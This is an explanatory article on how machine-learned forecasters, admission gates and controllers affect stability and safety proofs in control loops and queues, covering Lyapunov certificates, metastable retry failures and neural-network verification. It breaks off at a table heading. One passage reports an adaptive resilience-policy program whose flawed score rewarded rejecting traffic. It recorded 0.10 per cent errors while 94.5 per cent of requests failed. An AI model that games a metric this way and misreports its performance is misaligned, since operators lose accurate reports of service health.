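# Guarantees for learned controllers in safety-critical control loops

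## Control loops, queues and the guarantees they come with

In a control loop, a device repeatedly measures the state of a system, works out a correction and applies it. Thermostats, cruise control, aircraft autopilots and the frequency regulation of power grids all work this way. Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies these loops. Its central results are proofs that, under stated assumptions, a system will settle at its target or will never enter a state its designers have ruled out. Queueing theory, a branch of probability, studies systems in which work arrives at random and waits for service, such as telephone exchanges, road junctions and web servers. Its central proof is that the backlog stays finite as long as work arrives more slowly than the system can serve it.

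Engineers of safety-critical systems, where a failure can injure people or cut off a service they depend on, rely on both kinds of proof. They have also begun to use machine-learned models in the same loops to forecast demand, decide which requests to admit, or set the control action itself. The classical proofs assume a controller with a formula simple enough to analyse, and nobody can derive a stability proof directly from a neural network's formula. How far the classical guarantees still hold depends on exactly what they state and on their assumptions.

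### Feedback and stability

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is a chemical reactor or a cluster of servers. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online summary of a textbook chapter, describes feedback as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. A plant and controller connected this way form a closed loop, which becomes an open loop if the cycle is broken. Stability is a property of the whole loop, not of either part alone. Feedback can stabilize an unstable plant, but it can also make a stable plant oscillate, which is why FBSwiki lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback.

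The smallest useful example has a single number for its state. Let x(t) be the distance from the target at step t (degrees too warm, say) and u(t) the correction, and suppose the plant obeys

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

In the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), any deviation grows by a fifth at each step if there is no correction, so a deviation of 1 passes 6 after ten steps. The control u(t) = −0.7x(t) pushes back in proportion to the deviation. This gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so the deviation halves at each step and less than a thousandth of it remains after ten. More generally, a gain k in u = −kx gives x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)x(t), and the deviation shrinks for every k between 0.2 and 2.2. At k = 2.5, each correction overshoots so far that the state becomes −1.3 times its old value, and the swings grow.

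In this loop anyone can write down the whole trajectory. For most plants nobody can, and a method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892 gets round the difficulty. One looks for a function V of the state that behaves like stored energy: zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falling steadily along every trajectory. If such a Lyapunov function exists, the state must approach the target, and no one has to compute the path. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train neural networks as controllers together with functions of this kind. They write the required fall as

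V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −κV(x(t)),

where κ is a positive constant that sets the speed of convergence. For the scalar loop, try V(x) = x². It is zero at zero and positive elsewhere. One step later its value is (0.5x)² = 0.25x², a fall of 0.75x², so the condition holds with κ = 0.75, and that is the entire proof.

The check requires the inequality to hold at every state in some region, regardless of where the controller came from. A line of algebra is enough to check this for a controller with one coefficient, but a neural network requires a program that can bound the network's output over whole regions of states at once. A Lyapunov function together with a checked proof that its conditions hold is called a certificate.

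Such proofs usually cover only some starting states. Suppose the actuator in the scalar example cannot push harder than 1 in either direction. At x = 3 the formula gives −2.1, but the actuator delivers only −1. The next state is 2.6, and the loop still settles. At x = 6 the next state is 6.2, and the state keeps growing. The boundary is at 5, where the largest available push exactly cancels the plant's growth of 0.2x. The states between −5 and 5 make up the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop settles.

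A certificate often covers only some of the starting states from which the system stays within bounds and converges. Yang and colleagues give the example of a plant with two state variables that both shrink by a tenth at each step, examined over a square. Every trajectory that starts inside the square stays inside and converges, but earlier methods could certify only the inscribed circle, about 79 per cent of the area, because they accepted only level sets of V that fit wholly within the square.

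### A controller that is slightly wrong

Suppose a trained model replaces the formula and outputs −0.7x + e, where the error e may change with time and state. The loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e(t). How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what we know about e.

The loop still settles at zero if the error shrinks along with the state, so that |e| stays below c|x| for some fixed c under 0.5. In that case |x(t+1)| is at most (0.5 + c)|x(t)|, and 0.5 + c is less than 1. This condition allows large errors. At x = 2 the correct output is −1.4, but any output strictly between −2.4 and −0.4 still moves the state closer to zero.

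Models fitted to data rarely have errors that vanish exactly at the target, though. A more realistic assumption is that |e| never exceeds some constant d. Then |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(t)| + d, and applying this again and again gives

|x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x(0)| + d(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …).

The first term shrinks to zero and the sum in brackets never exceeds 2, so the state ends within 2d of zero. No better bound is possible, since a constant error of d holds the state at exactly 2d. The factor of 2 comes from how quickly the original loop shrinks deviations. If the loop shrank them by only a tenth at each step, the same error could hold the state 10d from zero.

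Control theorists call the general version of this input-to-state stability. Grüne (2004), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, dates the idea to 1989 and states it as an inequality with two terms, one that depends on the starting state and fades with time, and one that depends only on the size of the largest perturbation. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, includes estimation errors among the outside inputs that the theory covers, so it is reasonable to treat a model's mistakes as a disturbance. The hard part is finding d, because the bound has to hold at every state the loop visits, and a model's average error on a test set doesn't guarantee that.

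### Safety is a separate promise

A control loop that eventually settles where it should is stable, but it is safe only if it never enters a bad state along the way. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this distinction to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs, in which safety means that bad things do not happen and liveness means that good things eventually do. In control, the designer chooses a set of safe states, and the loop is safe if that set is forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same definition.

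A test for invariance uses a function h that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. In the 1940s Nagumo showed that, for smooth systems in continuous time, if h has a nonzero slope on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on that boundary. Barrier functions build on this idea, and engineers now use them to constrain a controller's output while the system runs.

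A stable loop can still leave the safe set. With a gain of 2, the same plant follows x(t+1) = −0.8x(t), which is stable because x² falls by 36 per cent at every step. Suppose the safe set is every x from −0.5 upward. From x = 1 the next state is −0.8, which is outside the set, even though the state eventually converges to zero. With a gain of 0.7 the state never changes sign, so this cannot happen. A loop can also stay in the safe set without converging to zero. A gain of 0.2 gives x(t+1) = x(t), so the state stays wherever it starts.

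Lyapunov functions do provide some safety guarantees. Because V never rises, a trajectory that starts with |x| at most 0.5 stays within that range, so the loop with gain 2 is safe from there. Ames and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive because it requires every smaller level set to be invariant as well. The example supports them in a small way, since trajectories from starting points up to x = 0.625 also avoid the wall, but V does not certify them. Stability does imply safety when the safe set itself is asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories starting near it converge to it. As *Safety Under State Uncertainty* notes, such a set is necessarily invariant. A stable target point inside a safe set does not guarantee that the set is invariant.

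Controller error can create the same gap. With the earlier gain of 0.7 and a constant error of −0.3, the state starts at zero and moves to −0.3, −0.45, −0.525 and on towards −0.6. It stays within the 2d bound throughout, but the plant hits the wall at the third step.

### Queues, load and capacity

A queue is a plant as well, with the backlog as its state. Neely (2010), in *Stability and Capacity Regions for Discrete Time Queueing Networks*, describes it by

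Q(t+1) = max[Q(t) − b(t), 0] + a(t),

where a(t) is the work that arrives in time slot t and b(t) the work that the server can do in it. Random arrivals keep knocking the backlog upward, so nobody expects it to settle at zero. Neely compares four definitions of queue stability. The strongest, which under mild conditions implies the others, requires the long-run average of the expected backlog to be finite.

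The load, written ρ, is the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which the system can serve it. In the simplest model there is a single server, arrivals come independently of one another at a constant average rate, and service times follow an exponential distribution. The mean time that a request spends in the system, waiting included, is then 1/(capacity − arrivals). For a server that can handle 100 requests a second:

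| Arrivals per second | Load ρ | Mean time in system | Mean number in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.02 s | 1 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.1 s | 9 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 s | 99 |
| 110 | 1.10 | no steady value | grows by 10 a second |

Raising the arrival rate from 90 to 99, an increase of 10%, makes the delay ten times longer. The stability guarantee holds at both rates, so stability alone is not enough for an operator who has promised answers within half a second.

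At 110 arrivals a second, the formula no longer applies. Neely proves that when average arrivals exceed average service, the backlog divided by the elapsed time tends to the difference between the two rates, here 10 requests a second. After ten minutes, 6,000 requests are waiting, and a new request waits a minute. If arrivals then drop to 90 a second, the spare capacity of 10 a second takes another ten minutes to clear the queue.

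Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, point out that when arrival and service rates are exactly equal, the expected backlog of a simple random queue grows without limit, like the square root of time. The weaker definitions of stability accept such a queue because backlog divided by time still goes to zero, but the strongest does not. Neely shows that, under mild assumptions, the choice of definition matters only when the rates are equal. One of these assumptions is that average arrivals and average service both converge, which is required for the simple comparison between them. The average service rate may not converge under a policy that keeps changing as it learns.

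To prove stability for a queue, theorists adapt Lyapunov's method. Random arrivals make it impossible for V to fall at every step, so they look at its drift, the expected change over one step. The Foster–Lyapunov theorem applies to a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one, provided that its states are countable and each can reach every other. It requires a non-negative function V, a finite set F of backlogs and a positive number ε such that

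E[V(Q(t+1)) − V(Q(t)) | Q(t) = q] ≤ −ε for every q outside F,

with the expected next value of V finite for every q inside F. The chain then keeps returning to F within a finite average time and has a settled long-run distribution. Eryilmaz and Srikant (2011), in *Asymptotically Tight Steady-State Queue Length Bounds Implied By Drift Conditions*, call this theorem and its variants the primary tools for studying queue stability.

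The single-queue case in Gaitonde and Tardos illustrates the condition. In each slot, a packet arrives with probability λ, and the server, if it has a packet, completes it with probability μ. If V is the backlog, its drift is λ − μ whenever the queue is not empty. With λ = 0.45 and μ = 0.5, the drift is −0.05, and F contains only the empty queue.

The squared backlog, Q², can be used to bound the mean backlog as well as to show that the queue is stable. For these rates the expected change in Q² is at most 0.5 − 0.1Q. In the long run the average change must be zero, so the mean backlog cannot exceed 5. The exact value is 4.5. Eryilmaz and Srikant note that bounds of this type are often much looser when several queues share servers, and show how to tighten them as the load approaches capacity.

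When a system has several queues, its load is a combination of arrival rates, one for each queue. The capacity region is the set of combinations that at least one policy can serve with a finite backlog. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (Walton and Xu, 2021) gives an example with two queues that each have their own server and share a third, which can help only one queue at a time. If every server completes one job per slot, each queue can take at most 2 jobs per slot, and the two together can take at most 3. Rates of 1.6 and 1.2 are therefore inside the region, but 1.6 and 1.6 are outside it because they total 3.2, even though either queue could handle its load if it had the shared server to itself.

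In this literature, overload means that arrival rates fall outside the capacity region. Walton and Xu restate the classical theorem that no policy, learned or otherwise, can then keep the queues stable. Training may help a system use the capacity it has, but only adding capacity or refusing work brings an overloaded system back to a finite backlog.

Inside the region some policy works, but the right one might depend on arrival rates that nobody knows. MaxWeight, a scheduling rule due to Tassiulas and Ephremides, works without those rates. For each set of queues that the system could serve together, the scheduler multiplies each queue's length by its service rate and adds up the results. It then serves the set with the largest sum. For example, suppose 12 cars are waiting on the north–south road at a junction and can clear at 0.5 a second, while 20 cars are waiting on the east–west road and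 can clear at 0.25 a second. The sums are 6 and 5, so the north–south road gets the green light even though its queue is shorter.

MaxWeight stabilises the queues for any arrival rates strictly inside the capacity region. The proof uses a drift argument on the squared queue lengths. The rule requires known service rates. Walton and Xu observe that it tolerates adversarial arrivals but may not tolerate adversarial job sizes.

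The result also concerns jobs that need one service and then leave. *Stability and Instability of the MaxWeight Policy* (2019) reports that in large networks, where jobs move from one queue to the next, MaxWeight lacks the robust stability of a related rule called BackPressure. The paper proves stability for MaxWeight in particular layouts, such as queues in series with constant mean work rates, and for a weighted version of the rule.

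### Where a learned model enters

A learned component is any part of the loop whose behaviour comes from data. It can appear in three places, and it disturbs a different quantity in each.

A forecaster predicts load or supply and leaves the decision to people or to another program. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the country's electricity grid, uses one in its control room called Quartz Solar, which predicts solar panel output from satellite images and weather data. According to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025), the forecast helps NESO decide how much reserve capacity to buy. Open Climate Fix, the non-profit that built the tool, claims in its announcement *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* that the tool is 2.8 times as accurate as NESO's earlier forecasts.

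According to the operator's project page, NESO's *PV Nowcasting*, the work was meant to find out whether better predictions would allow less "spinning reserve", meaning generators that run below full output so that they can make up a shortfall quickly. The model does not control generators directly, but its output helps to set the margin between supply and demand. When it predicts too much sun, that margin is smaller than the grid's operators believe.

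A gate admits, delays or rejects each incoming request, and so changes a(t). Of the three, only a gate can reduce an overload to a load the system can carry, because it can refuse some of the work. *Multi-Objective Adaptive Rate Limiting in Microservices Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learned gate for microservices, the small cooperating programs behind many web services. It sets request limits using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward, instead of a conventional algorithm such as the token bucket, which holds traffic to a preset average rate. The paper reports 82 per cent fewer incidents of degraded service over a 90-day deployment that handled 500 million requests a day. The developers took these measurements themselves, and the results describe the traffic of those 90 days, but a drift condition has to hold at every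 backlog outside a finite set, including backlogs the system has not yet reached.

Admission control is difficult because work can grow after it is admitted. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) studies servers for large language models, where a request takes up more memory as the model writes its answer. In a simulated run of 20,000 requests, a gate that checked only whether memory was currently free led to 2,232 evictions, in which requests lost their memory before they had finished. A fixed cap of five new requests per cycle eliminated evictions, cut mean latency by 18.9 per cent and raised throughput by 28.3 per cent. The researchers found the cap by trying the whole numbers from 1 to 10, guided by a simple equilibrium calculation. This gate uses no learning and is a fair baseline for learned gates.

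A controller directly sets the action, which is u(t) in a physical plant or the choice of which queue to serve in a queueing system. At a traffic signal, for example, the state is the length of the line on each approach road, and the action is which approaches get a green light. Walton and Xu name signal control among the applications of MaxWeight. A reinforcement-learning policy can take the same measurements and return the same kind of decision, but it computes the decision with a trained network instead of MaxWeight's sum. A junction needs both a safety guarantee, that crossing streams never have green together, and a stability guarantee, that the lines stay finite.

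Reinforcement learning theory does not supply the missing proof, because it commonly assumes a finite number of states and bounded rewards. Walton and Xu caution that queues often satisfy neither assumption, since a backlog can grow without limit.

Competition between learners also increases the spare capacity needed to guarantee bounded queues. Gaitonde and Tardos analyse queues that each learn which server to use, with algorithms whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The queues stay bounded if servers give priority to older packets and a central scheduler could handle twice the arrivals. With less spare capacity, these algorithms no longer guarantee bounded queues, even at arrival rates that a central scheduler could serve. If servers choose at random among the packets they receive, the spare capacity needed can grow with the number of queues.

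Researchers and engineers have proposed five approaches for when the classical proofs no longer hold: verify the learned component, put a safeguard around it, let it choose only among stable controllers, bound the harm as a function of its error, or keep it out of the control loop.

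## How a wrong load forecast or admission decision can break a guarantee

A wrong prediction in a queueing system may only make some requests wait longer than necessary, or it may make the backlog grow without limit even though the servers have spare capacity. The size of the error is a poor guide to which happens, since some systems stay stable even under the worst possible ranking of jobs, while a perfect prediction makes others unstable.

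### One server that never idles

*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies content moderation, where a model sorts flagged posts into classes and a human reviewer takes them in an order that depends on the predicted class. A wrong prediction puts a post in the wrong place in the queue, but the queue stays stable at any load below one as long as the policy is work-conserving, meaning that the reviewer never idles while a post is waiting.

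The reason is clear if we count work instead of jobs. Let W be the time the server would need to finish everything now in the system. While the server is busy, W falls by one second per second, whichever job it is working on, and a new arrival adds the same amount to W wherever it joins the line. If a one-minute job and a ten-minute job arrive together, the server is free again after eleven minutes in either order, but the short job finishes after one minute if it goes first and after eleven if it goes second.

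The drift argument for a single queue therefore also applies to W². At any load below one, the expected change in W² is negative once W is large, and the calculation does not use the ranking. Dieker and Shin (2012), in *From Local to Global Stability in Stochastic Processing Networks*, use similar quadratic functions of the workload to construct proofs about whole networks.

The argument assumes that a wrong prediction leaves the amount of work unchanged. It fails if the server loses time switching between jobs, if it sits idle waiting for a predicted urgent job, or if a bad admission forces it to restart jobs, as happens when memory overflows in language-model serving.

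### Priorities in a network

When jobs visit several stations in turn, a station can run out of work while jobs it will have to serve later are stuck at another station. Rybko and Stolyar published the standard example in 1992. It has two stations, A and B. Jobs on one route visit A and then B, and jobs on the other visit B and then A. Suppose one job a minute arrives on each route, and service takes an average of 0.1 minutes at a job's first stop and 0.6 minutes at its last. Each station handles the first stop of one route and the last stop of the other, so its load is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7.

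Now let both stations give priority to jobs at their last stop, because those jobs are nearly finished. Suppose 100 jobs are waiting at A for their first stop and the rest of the network is empty. A sends them to B at ten a minute, but B completes fewer than two a minute, so a long line of last-stop jobs forms at B. Until B clears that line, it does no first-stop work, and jobs that enter the network at B pile up there.

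Let T be the number of minutes B needs to clear its last-stop jobs. In that time the original 100 jobs and T new ones come through from A, and each takes 0.6 minutes, so

T = 0.6(100 + T), which gives T = 150.

After 150 minutes, 150 jobs are waiting at B for their first stop and the rest of the network is nearly empty. This matches the starting position, except that the stations are swapped and there are 50% more jobs. The next phase lasts 225 minutes and leaves 225 jobs at A, and after ten phases the backlog is close to 5,800. During the first phase, A works for only 25 of the 150 minutes, even though it never idles while a job is waiting there.

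This calculation uses averages, but the conclusion also holds for random arrivals and service times. Ye (2007), in *A Paradox for Admission Control of Multiclass Queueing Network with Differentiated Service*, shows that with these priorities the network is stable if and only if each station's load is below one and the loads of the two last stops add up to less than one. Here they add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the network is unstable. The extra condition is needed because, in a network that starts empty, the two stations never serve last-stop jobs at the same time. While A serves a last-stop job, its first-stop jobs cannot move on to B, so B receives no last-stop work, and vice versa. Theorists call the two last stops a virtual station because together they have only the capacity of a single station.

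A scheduler that ranks jobs by expected remaining work chooses these priorities, because a last-stop job has 0.6 minutes left on average and a first-stop job has 0.7. It would therefore destabilise the network even if a model predicted those averages perfectly. A trial on a single server would not reveal the fault.

An ordinary forecast error can also make a stable network unstable. Suppose planners expect 0.8 jobs a minute on each route. The last stops then have a combined load of 0.96, and the network is stable. If 0.85 jobs a minute arrive instead, the combined load is 1.02 and the backlog grows, even though each station's load is still below 0.6. An operator who watches only each station's expected load would see no reason for concern.

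Reversing the priority makes this network stable. Dieker and Shin prove that serving the job with the fewest completed stops keeps networks of this kind stable whenever every server's own load is below one. The rule needs a counter on each job but no predictions. Ranking by the length of the current stop happens to give the same order here, 0.1 before 0.6, but in some two-station networks with longer routes, shortest-first ranking at each station is itself unstable. Verloop, Borst and Núñez Queija (2005), in *Stability of size-based scheduling disciplines in resource-sharing networks*, find that size-based ranking can cause instability even at arbitrarily low load when a job needs several resources at once, as a data transfer needs every link on its path.

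MaxWeight can also need a forecast, although not when jobs leave after one service. *Stability and Instability of the MaxWeight Policy* constructs a network with two groups of 31 queues in which the backlog under MaxWeight grows without limit at a load of only 0.68. The paper proves that a weighted version is stable, but that version divides each queue's term by the true load at that queue. Those loads have to be known or estimated, so the proof assumes a forecast.

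Ye shows that admitting less traffic can itself cause instability. He adds two intermediate stations to the network, where jobs passing from their first stop to their last wait behind a separate stream of high-priority traffic. When that traffic arrives at a rate of 8/9, it delays the jobs enough to keep the last stops from flooding, and the network is stable. When an admission gate cuts the rate to 1/3, the queues grow without limit. In simulations, the average queue also shortened as more traffic entered, over a range in which the network was always stable, so the effect is not limited to a jump at one critical value. In another of his examples, speeding up every server by the same factor has the same effect as admitting less and makes a stable network unstable.

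These networks show that load below one at every station does not guarantee stability in general, although they are small and artificial, and most real systems have no such pair of opposed priorities. Researchers still use the Rybko–Stolyar network to test new control methods. *Dynamic Control of a Make-to-Order Manufacturing System under Throughput Time Constraints* (2026) runs it with each server 95 per cent utilised, a load at which the wrong priority makes the network unstable.

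### Retries

Queueing proofs usually assume that the arrival rate does not depend on the backlog, but on the internet it often does, because clients resend requests that go unanswered past a time limit.

For example, a server might handle 100 requests a second, with clients that wait two seconds and make at most three attempts. A forecast puts the evening's demand at 90 requests a second, but 110 arrive. The backlog grows by 10 a second, and after twenty seconds it reaches 200 requests, or two seconds of work. From then on, every new request times out before the server reaches it. Clients make three attempts each, and the server works on attempts that have already timed out.

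Suppose demand now falls to 80 fresh requests a second. Without retries, the server would clear its backlog at 20 requests a second. With three attempts per request, it receives 240 a second and the backlog grows by 140 a second. The overload continues after its cause has gone, until fresh demand drops below about 33 requests a second and three times that load fits within the server's capacity of 100. At any demand between 33 and 100, the same server with the same clients can either run smoothly or stay overloaded, depending on what happened earlier.

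The Foster–Lyapunov condition fails in this system because the drift is −20 a second while the backlog is short but +140 a second once it is long. The server therefore had no stability guarantee, even during the months it ran well at a load of 0.8. A real server drops requests when its finite buffer is full, but clients retry the dropped requests too.

Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines it as a temporary failure whose effect persists after the original fault has gone, and describes it as rare but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises a survey of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Spotify. Retries sustained more than half of them. In one worked case, a system built for 300 requests a second ends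 up with 280 original requests and 280 retries each second. The survey covers only failures that its researchers had classed as metastable, so it can't give their share of all outages. For AWS alone, though, it found that at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade were metastable.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) sets out the prevailing classification of metastable failures. It has four classes, because the trigger and the effect that sustains the failure can each either add load or cut capacity. A learned component can cause either kind of trigger. A gate that admits too much adds load, and a forecast that leads an operator to switch off servers too early cuts capacity. In both cases, the failure can continue even if the prediction was wrong for less than a minute and has been correct since.

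### Capacity that arrives late

Many services automatically adjust how many servers they run. New servers take time to start, and a correction based on old measurements can do more harm than the shortage it was meant to fix.

Suppose a service with constant demand is ten servers short. Every minute, its scaling program orders as many servers as are currently missing, and each order takes effect three minutes later. The program orders ten servers at the start and ten more at each of the next two minutes, because none have arrived yet. At minute 3 the shortage is gone, but the later orders keep arriving, and by minute 5 the service has 20 servers too many. The program then removes too many, and at minute 10 the service is 40 short.

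If x(t) is the shortage, the loop is

x(t+1) = x(t) − kx(t−2),

with k = 1. Without the delay, deviations would shrink for any k between 0 and 2. With it they shrink only if k is below about 0.62, so a program that ordered half the shortage each time would settle. It would also react more slowly, and if the shortage came from a burst that ended within two minutes, every server ordered for it would arrive after the peak.

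Forecasting demand three minutes ahead would let the program order servers in time, which is the main reason to use a learned forecaster here. But a forecast error then goes uncorrected for three minutes. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 requests a second, the operator provides capacity for 1,050, and 1,100 arrive. By the time extra servers can start, 9,000 requests are waiting and a new one waits almost nine seconds. If clients time out after two seconds, a retry storm has already begun, and capacity for 1,100 requests a second will no longer end it.

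Gates also have delays. The learned rate limiter in *Multi-Objective Adaptive Rate Limiting in Microservices Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* collects measurements every 10 seconds and smooths them with a running average that gives nine-tenths of the weight to its previous value. If the smoothing runs at every collection, the average takes about 70 seconds to reflect half of a sudden change in traffic. The bursts in the paper's tests lasted between 30 and 120 seconds. The limiter also waits at least 30 seconds between changes to avoid constant switching, and each change can cut the limit by at most half.

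These delays matter even if the trained network always makes the best choice. Suppose a fault cuts a service's capacity from 100 requests a second to 20 while demand stays above 100. The limiter detects this at once and makes the largest cut every time, lowering the admission rate from 100 requests a second to 50, 25 and then 12.5. In the first minute it still admits 1,050 more requests than the service can handle, which take over 50 seconds to clear at 20 a second.

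### A gate sees only what it admits

A gate that learns from its own traffic can measure the load from a request only if it admits that request, so it never gets the data to correct some of its errors.

Suppose a gate admits only the types of request that a model estimates will take less than 50 milliseconds. One type normally takes 10 milliseconds, but during an hour of database trouble the model learns an estimate of 80. The gate then rejects every request of that type, so no new measurement can correct the estimate. If the estimate were too low instead, the gate would admit the requests, and their measured times would correct it. Retraining does not help, because the new data contain only admitted requests, and the model would appear accurate when tested on the same data. On a single server this bias does not harm stability, but the system turns away users it could have served.

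Retries distort the data in the other direction. In the example above, a forecaster that counts attempts would record a demand of 240 requests a second when users made 80.

*When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts* (Barot and Borkhatariya, 2026) describes how failing to account for rejected requests distorted its own experiment. A program chose settings every minute for a small web service, including those of its circuit breaker, a software switch that temporarily stops calls to a failing service. The program learned from a score based on response times and errors, but the first version measured both behind the breaker. Calls that the breaker rejected were not counted as errors and were recorded with durations near zero, so the score favoured the settings that rejected the most traffic. In one scenario, the program recorded an error rate of 0.10 per cent while 94.5 per cent of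 users' requests failed.

A second bug, a confusion between fractions and percentages, contributed to that figure by making every breaker a hundred times too strict. With both bugs fixed and limits on which settings the program could try, 0.1 per cent of requests failed in the same scenario. All the runs used artificial faults on one laptop, so the percentages are weak evidence about other systems. The mistake could happen at any scale, though, and Barot and Borkhatariya found it only by comparing the program's records with those of the traffic generator.

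Counting rejections as failures corrects the score but does not show what effect a rejected request would have had. Measuring that effect requires the gate to admit some requests that are predicted to be harmful. The corrected program similarly retries rejected settings after 30 minutes, in case the fault has changed. In a test with a steady stream of errors, its score dropped visibly when it retried them.

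### What a rate limiter's tests leave unproved

The evaluation of the learned rate limiter is fairly typical of what developers measure. *Multi-Objective Adaptive Rate Limiting* trains two neural networks to raise or lower a request limit in steps of up to 50 per cent, using eight inputs, including the request rate, processor use and queue length. The reward gives a weight of 0.5 to the share of requests that succeed, 0.4 to response time and 0.1 to "stability", a term that penalises sudden changes in the limit but does not measure whether the backlog stays finite.

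The limiter was tested against five alternatives, including a fixed limit and a conventional feedback controller, under daily cycles, random bursts and a mixture of the two. The paper's abstract gives a throughput gain of 23.7 per cent over fixed limits, but its conclusion gives 30.9 per cent. With the limiter, the slowest 1 per cent of requests took at least 410 milliseconds under daily cycles, 710 under bursts and 550 under mixed traffic. The target was 500 milliseconds, so more than 1 per cent of requests missed it under bursts and mixed traffic, although the limiter did better than the fixed limit.

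The conclusion also claims robustness to denial-of-service attacks and infrastructure failures, but the paper gives no measurements for either. The problem statement includes limits on excessive delay, errors and resource use, but no term in the networks' training formulas enforces them.

A stability proof for this gate would have to show negative drift at long backlogs for every combination of the other seven inputs. It would also have to allow for measurements that may be a minute old and count retries as arrivals. The paper gives no such argument and lists safety guarantees as a topic for future research.

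## Proving that a learned controller is stable and safe

The most direct way to restore the guarantee is to prove it for the trained network itself. A program checks every state in a chosen region before the controller is connected to the plant, and the controller then runs exactly as trained. This avoids having to build a second controller, prove it safe, and work out what happens when control passes to it. The proof covers the whole region, including states that the plant might reach once in ten years and that a simulation could miss.

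Learned controllers may also be worth the effort. Classical design methods that come with a proof mostly produce linear or polynomial controllers, and *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that trained networks with proofs have outperformed them.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

Researchers usually train two networks at once, the controller and the Lyapunov function V, against a mathematical model of the plant. Yang and colleagues first build as many of the required properties as they can into the networks' design. They take the controller network's output, subtract its output at the target, add the correct control for the target and clip the result to the actuator's limits. The controller therefore gives the correct control at the target whatever its weights are. They also construct V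 so that training has to secure only one Lyapunov condition, that V decreases at every step.

During training, a search program starts from random states in a box around the target and follows the gradient towards states where V fails to fall or where the next state leaves the box. Each violating state goes into the training data, and a training step then adjusts both networks to reduce violations on all states collected so far. These two steps repeat until the search stops finding violations, and then a separate program called a verifier checks the whole box. Computer scientists call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

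The verifier has to show that for every state x in the box, either V(x) is at least some threshold ρ, or the next state stays in the box and V falls by the required fraction. The states with V below ρ then belong to the region of attraction. If the check succeeds, the program tries a larger ρ, and if it fails, a smaller one, until it has nearly the largest threshold it can prove. Training could make the check easy to pass by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere, which would leave almost no states where V has to fall, so the training formula also rewards a large region.

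Earlier methods ran a computationally heavy solver in every round to produce the counterexamples. Yang and colleagues found that gradient search, which takes much less computation, was good enough for training, so the verifier needs to run only at the end. That final run is still necessary because gradient search can miss violations. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a quadrotor drone with twelve state variables, and even after prolonged refinement, a longer search with more restarts often found new violations.

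### Bounding a network over a whole region

A small network shows how a program can check infinitely many states. Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) again, and control it with two rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first computes a = max(x, 0), the second computes b = max(−x, 0), and the control is

u = −0.9a + 0.5b.

We want to prove that every x between −1 and 1 stays in that range and moves closer to zero.

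The crudest method bounds each term separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, and 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, so the next state lies between −2.1 and 1.7. These bounds are correct but too loose to be useful, because the calculation allows x to be 1 in one term and −1 in another.

Linear bound propagation avoids this by writing each bound as a line in x. Over this range, a is never below x or above (x + 1)/2, and b is never below −x or above (1 − x)/2. Substituting the appropriate line for each neuron gives

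0.25x − 0.45 ≤ x(t+1) ≤ 0.05x + 0.25.

The left side is never below −0.7 and the right side is never above 0.3, so the state cannot leave the range from −1 to 1, which proves safety in a single pass.

These bounds do not prove stability, because at x = 0.1 they allow a next state anywhere from −0.425 to 0.255, which could be further from zero than x. Branch-and-bound splits the range of x and bounds each part separately. On the right of zero, a = x and b = 0, so the next state is exactly 0.3x. On the left it is exactly 0.7x. The state's distance from zero therefore shrinks by at least 30 per cent at every step, and V = x² meets the Lyapunov condition with κ = 0.51.

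A proof attempt can fail on a good controller because the bounds are too loose. But if the first weight were −2.5 instead of −0.9, the state would go from 1 to −1.3, and no amount of splitting would produce a proof.

Most of the stability proofs below use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the VNN-COMP competition for network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024. It passes linear bounds through all the layers of the controller, the plant model and V, and splits the box into smaller ones wherever the result is inconclusive. Yang and colleagues changed it to favour splits at the target, where the required fall in V shrinks to zero and loose bounds can't prove it.

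### How the work grows with the number of variables

The example has one state variable and needed one split. Cutting each axis of a box into ten gives 100 pieces for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. Verifiers need fewer pieces because they split only where they must, but the number of variables is still the main limit on the method.

Shi and colleagues reduce the splitting by training the network on small boxes that together cover the region. Training reduces the verifier's own bound on the violation in each box. After each round, the program halves every box that it cannot yet verify, along the axis that helps most. This produces a controller that works and has tight bounds. The verifier then starts from these boxes instead of the whole region.

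The table gives results from the version Shi and colleagues published in June 2026, along with the earlier run times of Yang and colleagues. The third column gives each certified volume as a fraction of the volume of the box examined.

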